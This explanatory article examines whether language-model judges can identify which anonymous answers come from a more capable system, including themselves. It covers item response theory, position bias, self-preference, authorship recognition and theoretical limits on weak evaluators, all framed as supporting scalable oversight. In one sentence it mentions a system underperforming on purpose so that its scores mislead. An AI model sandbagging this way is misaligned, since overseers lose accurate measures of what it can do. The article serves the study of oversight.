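# Can language models tell which anonymous answers come from a stronger system than themselves?

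## What the question asks, and how it differs from picking the better answer

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another. They usually ask it whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better. They can also ask it about the systems that wrote the answers. Given two anonymous answers, can a language model tell that one came from a more capable system than the other, or from a more capable system than itself?

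A worked example in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from LASR Labs and six other institutions, illustrates the task. The problem comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It is to find the eigenvalues of the Hamiltonian H = ε σ·n, where ε is a constant energy, n is any unit vector and σ stands for the three Pauli matrices. The eigenvalues are the energies that a measurement can return. Two systems each correctly give the eigenvalues as +ε and −ε. One system, in 722 characters, states as a standard fact that σ·n has eigenvalues +1 and −1. The other, in 2,141 characters, derives this fact. The matrix squares to the identity, so each eigenvalue must be +1 or −1, and its trace is zero, so the two must have opposite signs. A third model receives both texts without names and must say which came from the more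 capable system. One could also ask it a harder question, which the researchers' prompt does not include, about whether either system is more capable than the third model itself.

The short text came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and the long one from glm-5.2, a much stronger model by the study's measure. The third model, kimi-k2-thinking, picked the long text, and did so again when the researchers swapped the order. It explained that the long text derives what the short one only states. It did not mention a slip in the derivation, where glm-5.2 wrote that the squares of the two eigenvalues add up to 1 instead of 2. A single item cannot show how often a model ranks two systems correctly, but this one illustrates most of what makes the question difficult.

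### Judge, source and capability gap

In the example, kimi-k2-thinking is the judge, the language model that receives the answers and the question about them. Each text is a candidate, an answer given to the judge without its author's name. The systems that produced the candidates, gpt-oss-20b and glm-5.2, are the sources. Capability is how well a system performs across a broad set of tasks, and it has to be measured independently of the candidates. A capability gap is the measured difference in capability between two sources, or between a source and the judge.

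Which system is stronger has to be established independently of the two texts, because otherwise the question would reduce to which text is better. The researchers therefore split their questions. The judge receives correct answers to questions that the three strongest models of the preceding half-year all solved. The researchers use the remaining, harder questions to measure capability, and the judge never receives answers to those. They calculate scores with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. On the resulting scale, gpt-oss-20b scores 0.01 and glm-5.2 scores 1.71.

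*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a simpler measure of strength, the share of questions each model solves when it answers alone. In the study, strong models argue over an answer in front of a smaller model that acts as judge, and the researchers choose pairs in which the debater solves more questions than the judge.

When a judge compares itself with a source, its answer is hard to grade if the two are close in strength, as in the Hamiltonian example. Across all its science questions, the saturation study estimates gpt-oss-20b at 0.10, the judge at 1.55 and glm-5.2 at 1.68, each with a margin of error of about 0.14. So the judge should place gpt-oss-20b well below itself. But the measurements hardly support marking any answer about glm-5.2 wrong, because its lead of 0.13 is within the margins of error.

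Capability also varies by domain. The same study puts MiniMax-M1 ahead of DeepSeek-R1-0528 by 1.30 in coding but behind it by 0.30 in mathematics, so which of the two is more capable depends on the domain.

### Four questions about the same answers

Someone could ask a judge which of two answers is correct, which is better, which came from the more capable system, or which the judge wrote itself. People confuse these four questions because a judge may well pick the same answer for all of them.

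An answer key settles correctness, but on easy problems correctness reveals little about the sources. Take the simplest form of item response theory, in which a system of capability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Suppose the stronger source has capability 1.7, the weaker one has 0, and the question is easy, with difficulty −2. The stronger source then solves it about 98% of the time and the weaker one about 88%. If their errors are independent, both solve roughly 86 of 100 such questions, only the stronger solves about 12, and only the weaker solves about 2. A judge that went by correctness alone could not tell the sources apart on most of the questions, and it would pick the wrong source on those 2.

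Which candidate is better depends on what the reader wants. The short Hamiltonian text contains no error, so a reader who wants a quick, clean answer could reasonably choose it. A strict examiner might choose the long one, because squaring the matrix leaves open the possibility that both eigenvalues are +1, and only the long text rules this out. The reader's taste doesn't change anything about the two systems. Choosing the better answer is a preference judgment, and much of the work on language models as judges collects judgments of this kind. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), for instance, every model in a group answers the same questions, then ranks all the answers by quality, including its own. The answers are shuffled and have the names removed, and the models are not asked about the systems that wrote them.

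A judge can also infer which source is stronger from which answer is better. Kimi-k2-thinking seems to have done this. In its written reasoning, it compares the two derivations, finds one more rigorous, and infers that the more capable source wrote it. The inference is sensible if stronger systems write better answers on average, but because a judge can rely on it, a correct ordering is weak evidence of any separate skill at recognising capability. To test for that skill, an experimenter would need pairs in which the weaker source wrote the better answer, and would check whether the judge still names the stronger source.

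Neither Hamiltonian text came from the judge, kimi-k2-thinking, but many experiments include the judge's own answer among the candidates. The judge may then recognise its own output (self-recognition) or favour it more than its quality warrants (self-preference). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates self-preference from quality by comparing rankings of the same answer. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank that the answer's own model gives it. If outside judges rank the answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the difference is +2. Writing good answers doesn't in itself raise a model's score on this measure, because outside judges rank those answers highly too.

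The reverse confusion also occurs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier self-recognition work, including an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer instead picked the one they judged best.

Identifying which model wrote an answer is a separate task, but it can interfere with judging which system is stronger. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) asked models to identify the family behind an output. It also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to name the exact model and its size class, from under 7 billion parameters to over 70 billion. An anonymous answer still carries its model's style, so a judge that knows the habits of a model family could rank two candidates by reputation, without weighing the reasoning in either. Such a judge would probably do poorly on a system it had never encountered.

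### Why the gap matters for oversight

As models improve, people find it harder to evaluate and supervise them, and there is some hope that other models can take over the work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of models AI oversight. It becomes difficult when the overseen system is at least as strong as its overseer. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined the field of scalable oversight around that case, as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

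*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own organisations, including in safety evaluations. It calls for research on how to verify these overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Both can be true, because a company can use a model for grading without adopting any method designed for overseeing a stronger system.

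When a judge grades an answer from a system well above its own level, an unfamiliar step may be a mistake or a sound move that the judge cannot check, and the verdict has the same format either way. If the judge could detect the gap, it could report lower confidence or pass the case to a stronger judge or a person. Otherwise, it has no way to know that this verdict deserves less weight than its verdict on a weaker system's answer. Examining itself more closely may not help the judge much, since Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues on theoretical grounds that an agent cannot find its blind spots from its own perceptions alone.

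The people who run an evaluation usually know which system wrote an answer and can look up its scores, and often that is enough to tell how strong the system is without asking a judge. But scores stop separating systems once the leading ones all come close to the maximum. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a survey by Akhtar and colleagues that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. A new system has no scores yet, and a system that underperforms on purpose has misleading ones. In these situations, the text of the answers may be most of the available evidence.

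Detecting a stronger source also carries a risk, because the judge might defer to it when it should object. Strong systems make mistakes too, as the slip in the Hamiltonian derivation shows. Detecting a gap helps oversight only if the judge, or the people who use its verdicts, then check more carefully.

### The kinds of evidence

There are few direct tests. The saturation study includes one, in which the judge is told that one of two models is more capable and has to say which. This tests pairwise ordering, not self-placement, in which the judge has to say whether a source is more or less capable than the judge.

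Most of the other evidence comes from related tasks. Researchers can compare weak judges' preference rankings with measured capability, though a match would show only that the answers those judges preferred tended to come from stronger systems. Self-assessment studies examine what models can report about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), for example, compares models' descriptions and predictions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour. Accurate self-knowledge would presumably help a judge place itself among other systems, but a model could have it and still misjudge those other systems.

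Panel data come from experiments with many judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) collected preferences from 20 models, chosen to include both strong and weak ones, with the names of the sources hidden. Such data can be used to test whether several judges together do better than one, although the verdicts are again about which answer is better. Theoretical work such as Mahran's examines what a judge with a limited ability to discriminate could establish even in principle. It can rule some things out, but experiments are needed to find how close actual models come to the limits.

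## How recognition is measured: pairwise ordering and self-placement

For both tasks, an experimenter first tests the capability of every source on one set of questions and ranks the sources. The sources then answer a separate set of questions. The experimenter removes names from these answers, along with any passage in which a model mentions its maker, then asks the judge about their sources and scores its replies against the ranking. In pairwise ordering, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the one from the more capable source. In self-placement, the judge decides whether a source is more capable than the judge itself, so it must also take the capability test.

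### The ranking behind the score

The simplest ranking uses benchmark accuracy, so a system that solves 80 of 100 questions ranks above one that solves 60. A judge that orders systems well by this ranking can tell which of them scores higher on that benchmark, with its particular mix of subjects. Accuracy works poorly near the top of the scale, where one lucky guess could raise a score of 97 to 98.

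Item response theory, the method used in the saturation study, gives more weight to questions that sharply separate strong systems from weak ones. Its margins of error show which pairs of systems are too close to order with confidence. An experimenter can drop these pairs or report results for large and small gaps separately. Dropping them will usually raise a judge's score because the remaining pairs are easier. This makes results from experiments with different cut-offs hard to compare.

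Rankings from human votes instead measure people's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote for the better of two responses, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. A judge that reproduces this ranking agrees with the voters, who may well reward capability but may also like a certain tone or layout.

The choice of reference ranking can change a score a great deal. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 judge responses from 22 systems. They ranked the systems by how each fared against one fixed opponent, and repeated this with every system as the opponent. They compared these rankings with two references using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. The average tau was 0.90 against the ranking produced by DeepSeek-V3's own verdicts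 on every pair of systems, but 0.48 against the Chatbot Arena ranking. If there are no ties, these values mean that about 95% and 74% of pairs, respectively, are in the same order as in the reference.

The higher figure shows only that the judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, since the reference comes from the same judge. Neither figure directly measures whether DeepSeek-V3 can recognise a more capable source, because its task was to choose the better response.

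### Two answers, shown in both orders

In the saturation study, the judge must explain its choice in two to four sentences and then reply with 1 or 2. It cannot say that it sees no difference, so a judge that guesses will be right about half the time. The prompt also presupposes that a gap exists, so a judge could do well on this task and still fail to notice, unprompted, that it was reading a much stronger system's work.

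Many judges also show position bias, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If the stronger source always came first, a judge that always chose the first answer would score 100%. The usual remedy is to present every pair twice, once in each order.

Suppose a judge sees 200 pairs in this way, with these results:

| Result over the two orders | Pairs | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
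|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 110 | 220 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Choice changes with the order | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 280 | 120 |

Of the 400 verdicts, 280 (70%) are correct. The judge made the same choice both times on 140 pairs and was right on 110 of them (79%). The 70% figure is the accuracy to expect when every pair needs a verdict. Setting aside the pairs on which the judge changes its choice raises expected accuracy to 79%, but leaves three pairs in ten without an answer. A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the judge is right both times. The judge scores 55% on this measure, well above the 25% expected from guessing independently each time.

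In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, a study of judges that favour their own answers, Mahbub and Feng (2026) discard verdicts that change with the order of the answers and report how often this happens. The more capable judges in their experiments change their choice less often. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that discarding verdicts leaves each judge with a somewhat different set of pairs. This can distort comparisons between judges, because one that changes its choice on all the hard pairs may score higher than one that gives consistent verdicts on them.

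Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of position bias in *OSCAR*. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B judged the same two responses in both orders, it chose the first in more than 99% of its verdicts. A judge this biased scores about 50% over both orders regardless of which systems wrote the responses, and it leaves almost no pairs with consistent verdicts to score. The model was doing a related task, picking the better response, but the bias could easily carry over to a prompt about capability, which also presents two responses in order.

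Showing the judge each pair in both orders stops position bias from favouring either source, but it doesn't recover the information that the bias has hidden. Liu and colleagues model the log-odds that a judge chooses the first answer, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it does to the probability that it doesn't. In their model, these log-odds equal the quality gap times the judge's sensitivity to quality, plus a fixed bonus for coming first and further terms for length and model family.

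A judge with a sensitivity of 1 that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time gives the first answer a bonus equal to the logarithm of 0.9/0.1, about 2.2. If one answer is better by 1 unit, an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would choose it 73% of the time. The biased judge chooses it 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second, which averages to 60%. Converting that average back into a quality gap would give 0.39 instead of 1.

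Liu and colleagues show that, for small gaps, the estimate is multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equal answers minus its chance of picking the second. Here D is 0.8, so the factor is 0.36.

A poor result over both orders can therefore mean that the judge misses the difference between the sources, or that it detects the difference but is influenced more by position. Adding a position term to the statistical model can help separate these explanations. With this term, the estimated sensitivity of the judge Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67 on held-out prompts. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was zero even with the term, so the data gave no sign that it could tell the responses apart. The correction can also change the ranking of the evaluated systems. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions, it put GPT-4 first, ahead of claude-v1, in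 agreement with human votes.

### From verdicts to one scale

Twenty sources make 190 pairs, and an experimenter may want to turn the verdicts on all of them into a single ranking to set beside the measured one. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every system a strength θ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

If system i has a strength of 1.5 and system j has 0.5, the difference is 1, and i should win 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, of their comparisons. Only differences matter, since adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction. A program searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. The equation has the same form as the item response equation for an easy question, with an opponent in place of the question.

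These strengths summarise the judge's verdicts, mistakes included. If a judge always takes length for a sign of capability, long-winded sources will come out strong. In the saturation study, the researchers therefore calibrate the verdicts against known capabilities. For each pair of systems they count how often the judge prefers one, add one to its wins and one to its losses so that the result is never infinite, and take the logarithm of the ratio. With 15 wins in 20 comparisons, this gives log(16/6), or 0.98. They then use systems of known capability to fit

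log-odds = k × (difference in capability),

where k measures how strongly the judge responds to capability. If k is 0.5, a value of 0.98 translates into a capability gap of about 2. If k is close to zero, the judge's verdicts have little to do with capability.

Calibration should also offset much of the shrinkage from position bias, because the bias reduces both the log-odds for a new system and k, and the researchers divide the first by the second. Dividing by a smaller k magnifies random errors, however, so a strongly biased judge still gives imprecise estimates. The researchers also exclude any benchmark on which k is zero or negative. This is sensible for predicting capability, but a measure of how often judges can order sources at all would need to count those benchmarks as failures.

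Bradley–Terry strengths put systems in a single order, but a judge's verdicts may not fit one, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older judges on which of two outputs followed an instruction better. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on about 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three systems were close in strength. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23%, however far apart the systems were. Random verdicts would be circular 25% of the time, so by this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance. Position bias explained some of the circular preferences for both judges, but others came from the judgments themselves.

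If a judge says that system A is more capable than B, B more capable than C, and C more capable than A, at least one verdict must be wrong, because three systems that differ in measured capability have only one correct order. Circular preferences about quality, by contrast, may be defensible, because one answer can win on clarity and another on detail. An experimenter can use circular capability verdicts to detect some of a judge's errors without a capability ranking. The check misses errors that don't produce a circle, such as a completely reversed ranking.

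Many of these errors cancel out over a large set of questions. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders, they found no circles among whole systems, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A few appeared when they showed each pair only once, in a random order. The choice of opponent still affected the rankings. One version of GPT-4o ranked just above an earlier GPT-4 model when the common opponent was Llama-3-70B, but below it when the opponent was Claude 3 Opus.

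### Placing the judge among the sources

In the simplest self-placement test, the judge reads one anonymous answer and rates the system that wrote it as more or less capable than the judge. In a longer version, the judge reads answers from several sources and ranks itself among them. The experimenter can then score the difference between that rank and the judge's measured rank. A judge whose measured rank is sixth out of ten but who places itself third has overrated itself by three places.

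In the two-way version, the share of correct replies depends heavily on which sources the experimenter includes. For example, a weak judge might be tested on 100 sources, of which 80 are stronger than the judge and 20 are weaker. If it replies "stronger" to 72 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, it is right about 72 stronger sources and 4 weaker ones, for a score of 76%. A program that always replied "stronger" without reading anything would score 80%.

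Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the accuracy on stronger sources and the accuracy on weaker ones. The judge correctly classifies 90% of the stronger sources and 20% of the weaker ones, so its balanced accuracy is 55%. The program gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. The judge does slightly better because it answers "stronger" for 90% of the stronger sources but only 80% of the weaker ones.

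Even the 55% may be luck. Only 20 sources are weaker than the judge, so one more correct reply about any of them would raise the balanced accuracy by 2.5 points. If the replies are independent, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the result is consistent with guessing. Adding stronger sources would hardly narrow that margin. The experimenter needs more weaker ones, which can be scarce when the judge is a small model and the sources are recent. When the judge is one of the strongest models, stronger sources are scarce instead.

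A judge might also answer from general knowledge. Given that its training ended a year ago, a model can reasonably infer that most systems in use today are stronger and answer "stronger" to every question. The inference may be accurate, but it doesn't depend on recognizing anything in the text, and giving the same answer every time scores no better than chance on balanced accuracy.

### The judge's own answer as the yardstick

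If a prompt asks a judge to compare an answer with "you", the basis for comparison is unclear, and the judge may have little idea how well it would have answered the same question. An experimenter can make the comparison concrete by having the judge answer the question first, then placing its answer beside the other source's. Over many questions, the share of comparisons the source wins would indicate whether it ranks above or below the judge, and by how much.

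The experimenter must decide whether to tell the judge which answer is its own. If the judge isn't told and doesn't recognise its writing, the task is pairwise ordering with the judge as one of the two sources. It can place itself correctly by comparing the answers, without any information about its own ability. If it is told or recognises its writing, it can base its verdict on a prior estimate of its ability instead of comparing the texts.

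In either version, the judge's answer serves as an anchor, the fixed answer with which every other system's answer is compared. Benchmarks often use anchors to reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing 22 systems with one another takes 231 comparisons per question, but only 21 if one of them is the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the choice of anchor matters, using 22 anchors, five judges and 750 user requests in more than 850,000 comparisons. They asked the judges which response was better, so their results are only indirect evidence about self-placement.

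Very strong and very weak anchors worked worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B agreed with the ranking from all pairs at a Kendall's tau of 0.96. The strongest system, OpenAI's o3, gave 0.82, and the low-ranking Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.83. On about 500 of the 750 requests, o3 beat every other system. Those comparisons show that o3 is strong, but they don't help rank the systems it beat.

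A weak judge that compares other systems' answers with its own has the same problem as the weak anchor. Suppose one source is 4 units above the judge on the Bradley–Terry scale and another is 6 units above. Even if the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the first source wins 98.2% of its comparisons with the judge's answers and the second wins 99.8%, a difference of one or two wins in 100 comparisons. The judge could answer the self-placement question correctly by placing both sources above itself and still have almost no information about how far above they are. The distance matters to an overseer because a system slightly above the judge calls for less caution than one far above it. Adding answers from several systems of known capability would give the experimenter reference points closer to the strong sources.

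Detecting a small gap between two systems takes many questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if one system wins 55% of the comparisons that separate the two, an experimenter needs 617 such comparisons for a reasonable chance of detecting the difference. Comparisons with o3 as the anchor often fail to separate two systems, so the total needed rises to 1,372, more than the 750 requests in the benchmark.

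The judge may also favour its own answer, a problem that an ordinary anchor doesn't have. Mahbub and Feng had models answer questions about long texts and then compare their answers with those of other models, on questions where only one of the two was correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of comparisons, but that answer was correct in only 66%. Weaker models made the opposite error, preferring other models' reasoning even when their own answer was right. If the same pattern held for judgments of capability, strong judges would place themselves too high and weak judges too low.

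### Whether the answers are anonymous

Experimenters remove names because a name alone can change a model's judgment. One researcher tested this by showing models the same Python code and changing only which model was named as its author. Three open-weight models reviewed 63 programs, each in a correct and a faulty version, and had to choose between merging the code into a project and testing it first. When an English prompt named Claude Opus 4.6 as the author, the probability that Qwen3.6-27B would merge the code was 19 percentage points higher than when the prompt gave no name. Invented names also raised the probability by about 8 points, so part of the effect came from naming any author.

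Another reviewer, gpt-oss-120b, became more cautious whatever the name, though less so with the names of models from OpenAI, which also made gpt-oss-120b. The reviewers did not share a ranking of reputations. With a Polish prompt, invented names made Qwen3.6-27B slightly less willing to merge. The experiment was small, was run with the models' extended reasoning turned off, and tested trust in code, not capability. But it isolates the effect of the label, since the code was identical each time. The same method would work for pairwise ordering. An experimenter could attach false names to two answers, swap the names, and see whether the verdict depends on the name or the text.

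Removing the names may not hide the author from a capable model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models from 11 laboratories. They gave frontier models one text at a time, without a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight laboratories, they were right at most 35% of the time, and they usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for a Claude model.

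Identifying the laboratory behind each answer wouldn't always let a judge rank two answers by reputation, since each laboratory releases both strong and weak models, but it would help when the laboratories differ greatly in standing. The risk that judges rank by reputation may be lower in the saturation study, because its main experiments rely mostly on open-weight models such as Kimi, Qwen and GLM, and the results of Desai and colleagues suggest that judges have more trouble identifying such models. A short solution to a physics problem may also contain fewer clues to its author than a story does. An attribution test can't show that judges use their knowledge of the author when they estimate capability, because its prompt explicitly asks for the author.

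Misattributions can help show whether a judge goes by an author's reputation or by the reasoning in the text. If a judge mistakes a Kimi K3 text for Claude's and goes by reputation, it should place Kimi K3 where it would place Claude. If it goes by the reasoning, the mistake should make little difference. An experimenter could ask for the capability verdict first, ask for the author's name afterwards in a separate conversation, and compare the errors.

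Stronger judges may be better at recognizing which system wrote an anonymous answer. On the related task of distinguishing human writing and ideas from AI-generated ones, Desai and colleagues find a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and general capability across 61 models. If judges order anonymous answers better as they become more capable, some of the improvement could come from knowing other systems' styles better.

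Mahbub and Feng tried to disguise the judge's own answer by replacing two words with synonyms, and judges then recognised their answers less often. In a check of 500 examples, human raters found the altered versions equal in quality to the originals. They also had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both texts would be in the judge's style, but this made judges recognise their own answers more often. With the differences in style gone, the judges apparently picked the answer whose content they agreed with.

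For judgments of capability, paraphrasing has another drawback, because it can alter the evidence. A model asked to rewrite the two Hamiltonian solutions in a common style might add the missing trace argument to the short one or correct the slip in the long one. The judge would then be assessing the rewriting model as well as the two sources. Code is easier to disguise because it can be tested afterwards. Mahbub and Feng restyled programs, confirmed that they still gave the same results on every test, and again found that judges recognised their own work less often. But a judge of capability may also go by how a program is organised, which restyling changes and the tests don't check.

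## Theory: what a weaker judge can and cannot distinguish

A judge can use only the differences between answers that it can detect, whatever the prompt and scoring. Mahran builds a theory of evaluation on this limit, which applies to human evaluators as well as language models. None of his theorems directly addresses ranking two systems that are both stronger than the evaluator, but they settle part of the question.

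### Cells and refinement

Mahran describes an evaluator by a perception map P, which gives what the evaluator perceives of each input. If P(s) = P(s′), the evaluator cannot tell s from s′, and the two inputs belong to the same cell. The cells form the evaluator's partition of all possible inputs. One evaluator's partition refines another's if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. The finer evaluator then distinguishes every pair of inputs that the coarser one does, and possibly more.

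The theory has one axiom, that an evaluator's output depends on an input s only through P(s), what the evaluator perceives of it. So if P(s) = P(s′), anything the evaluator computes from its perception is the same for s and s′, including grades, confidence estimates and guesses about the author.

In a small example, sources are asked "What is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers?" and each gives one of six possible answers. A coarse judge checks only whether the number is right. A fine judge can also tell how a wrong number was reached, whether a right number comes with working, and whether the working covers the first n odd numbers for every n, but it mistakes a pattern for a proof.

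| Answer | Coarse judge perceives | Fine judge perceives | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 9,900, from pairing 1 with 197 instead of 199 | Wrong | Slip | 0% | 0% |
| 2. 5,050, from adding the numbers 1 to 100 | Wrong | Wrong method | 0% | 0% |
| 3. 10,000, with no working | Right | No working | 0% | 0% |
| 4. 10,000, from the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16 | Right | Working | 50% | 0% |
| 5. 10,000, proved with 50 pairs that each add up to 200 | Right | Working | 50% | 50% |
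| 6. 10,000, from a proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² | Right | General proof | 0% | 50% |

The coarse judge has two cells, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The fine judge's partition refines these into five: {1}, {2}, {3}, {4, 5} and {6}. The last two columns show how often each source writes each answer. Separate tests have established that Y is the more capable source.

Both sources always give the right number, so the coarse judge can't tell them apart and has to guess. The fine judge can do better because only Y writes answer 6, the general proof. If it treats a general proof as a sign of capability, it is right whenever Y writes one, which is half the time, and guesses otherwise, so its accuracy is 75%. However, the partition doesn't determine how the judge interprets the difference. If it treated the general proof as padding and chose the other source, its accuracy would be 25%.

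Two partitions need not be nested. A third judge might check only whether a text proves a correct result, which gives it the cells {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. It cannot tell a wrong number from an unproved right one, but it separates answers 4 and 5, which the fine judge confuses. Mahran expects systems built differently to usually have incomparable partitions like these, so a judge that is weaker overall may still notice flaws that a stronger system misses. Together, the fine judge and the third judge separate all six answers. They would guess only when both sources write answer 5, for an accuracy of 87.5%.

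### Systems above the judge

Mahran uses an "echo test" to compare another system's perception with the evaluator's own. The evaluator sends an input, and the system passes if the evaluator cannot distinguish the reply from that input. Suppose the coarse judge sends all six answers. A system that cannot tell answer 1 from answer 3 must reply to both the same way, so it fails on at least one of them. A system that separates right numbers from wrong ones can pass, whether or not it perceives anything finer.

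If the evaluator tries every input, a pass proves that the system separates every pair the evaluator does. This is a lower bound, because the system may be only as sharp as the evaluator or far sharper. Mahran also proves that, as long as every cell contains a possible reply, no other test that the evaluator can grade certifies more about the system's sharpness.

If a system fails the test, the judge can conclude only that it confuses some pair of inputs, and even that assumes the system passes whenever it can. Mahran gives an example in which the judge reads only the final answer of each solution. One system misreads 8 as 3 but can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning, which the judge cannot do. The system fails the test, and the judge learns nothing about its ability to assess reasoning.

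Two sources that both distinguish everything the judge distinguishes can therefore pass every test the judge can grade, and the results need not rank them. A judge also sees only the capability a system shows, which may be less than it has. Both facts limit what a judge can prove, but it can still make informed guesses. If two strong sources habitually write different answers, as X and Y do, a judge that notices the difference can often guess which is stronger.

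In this theory, a judge can still discover that a source makes a distinction that the judge cannot. Suppose the fine judge sends answers 4 and 5, which look the same to it, and asks whether each is a complete proof. If the source answers no for one and yes for the other, it may have detected a difference that the judge missed. But the judge cannot check that the difference matters, because a source that based its answers on the number of commas could give the same replies. A source that answered at random could too, although repeating the questions would expose it if somebody kept track of which text was which.

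Mahran's argument that an agent cannot find its own blind spots applies to inputs the agent sees separately. A prompt that contains two answers is a new input with its own cell, so a judge may correctly order two answers that it cannot distinguish when it scores each one alone. But if the judge cannot distinguish this prompt from the same prompt with the answers swapped, it must pick the same position both times, and it is right in exactly one of the two orders.

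### Whether real judges fit the theory

Mahran's axiom implies that the same input always gets the same output. But *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random variation. Mahran treats randomness as part of the input, which works only if the experimenter can hold it fixed.

When that is impossible, the guarantees become probabilistic. Suppose a system cannot tell apart two inputs that the evaluator can, and replies at random. If its reply suits the first input with probability λ, it suits the second with probability at most 1 − λ, so the chance of passing on both is at most λ(1 − λ), which never exceeds 1/4. Over five rounds, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 1,024.

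The basic limit also applies to noisy judges. If two answers look identical to a judge, its verdicts on them vary in the same way, so averaging many verdicts only brings both averages closer to the same value. But real judges also notice some differences only part of the time. A judge that notices a difference 10% of the time neither separates the answers nor confuses them in Mahran's sense, and he leaves open whether his results extend to such cases.

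Long reasoning fits the theory more easily, because the evaluator can be the whole running system, including its prompt and tools. A judge that reasons at length or runs code may distinguish answers that it would confuse in a quick verdict. The theorems then apply to this slower judge, which has finer cells. A limit found for one configuration of a model therefore needn't hold for another.

A more serious difficulty is that Mahran counts every route from input to output as perception, including verbatim copying. A language model that can repeat any answer word for word therefore separates every pair of answers. In theory its partition is as fine as possible, so the theorems place no limit on it. Mahran acknowledges this and attributes such a model's errors to a lack of competence, since separating two inputs is necessary for judging them correctly but not sufficient.

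The theory therefore describes a judge with a narrow rubric, such as the coarse judge above, better than it describes a model that reads both texts in full. That model's difficulty is usually working out what the differences between the texts mean.

### Checking an answer and producing one

A judge may be able to assess an answer that it could not have written. For example, there is no known efficient general method for finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. In an experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models with about a billion parameters learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones without learning to produce them.

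Choosing between answers can be even easier than checking a single one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proves that any system able to verify single answers can also pick the correct one from a list, but that the reverse does not hold. Producing an answer can be easier than checking one when a question has many correct answers. A system asked for two networks with different structures can give them different numbers of links, but a checker may receive two networks whose difference is hard to find. Experimental results are also mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study in which models were no better at checking answers than at producing them on a set of factual questions, and another that found cases where they were better at producing them.

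Checking has less of an advantage when the source is strong. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then judge one another's solutions as correct or incorrect without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak sources tended to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong sources more often carried an early mistake consistently through a well-organised argument. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested reasoning models.

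The judges often checked a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing the results, which removes much of the supposed advantage of checking over solving. On hard problems, when a judge rejected a correct solution, its own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy at checking closely tracked its ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the judge was.

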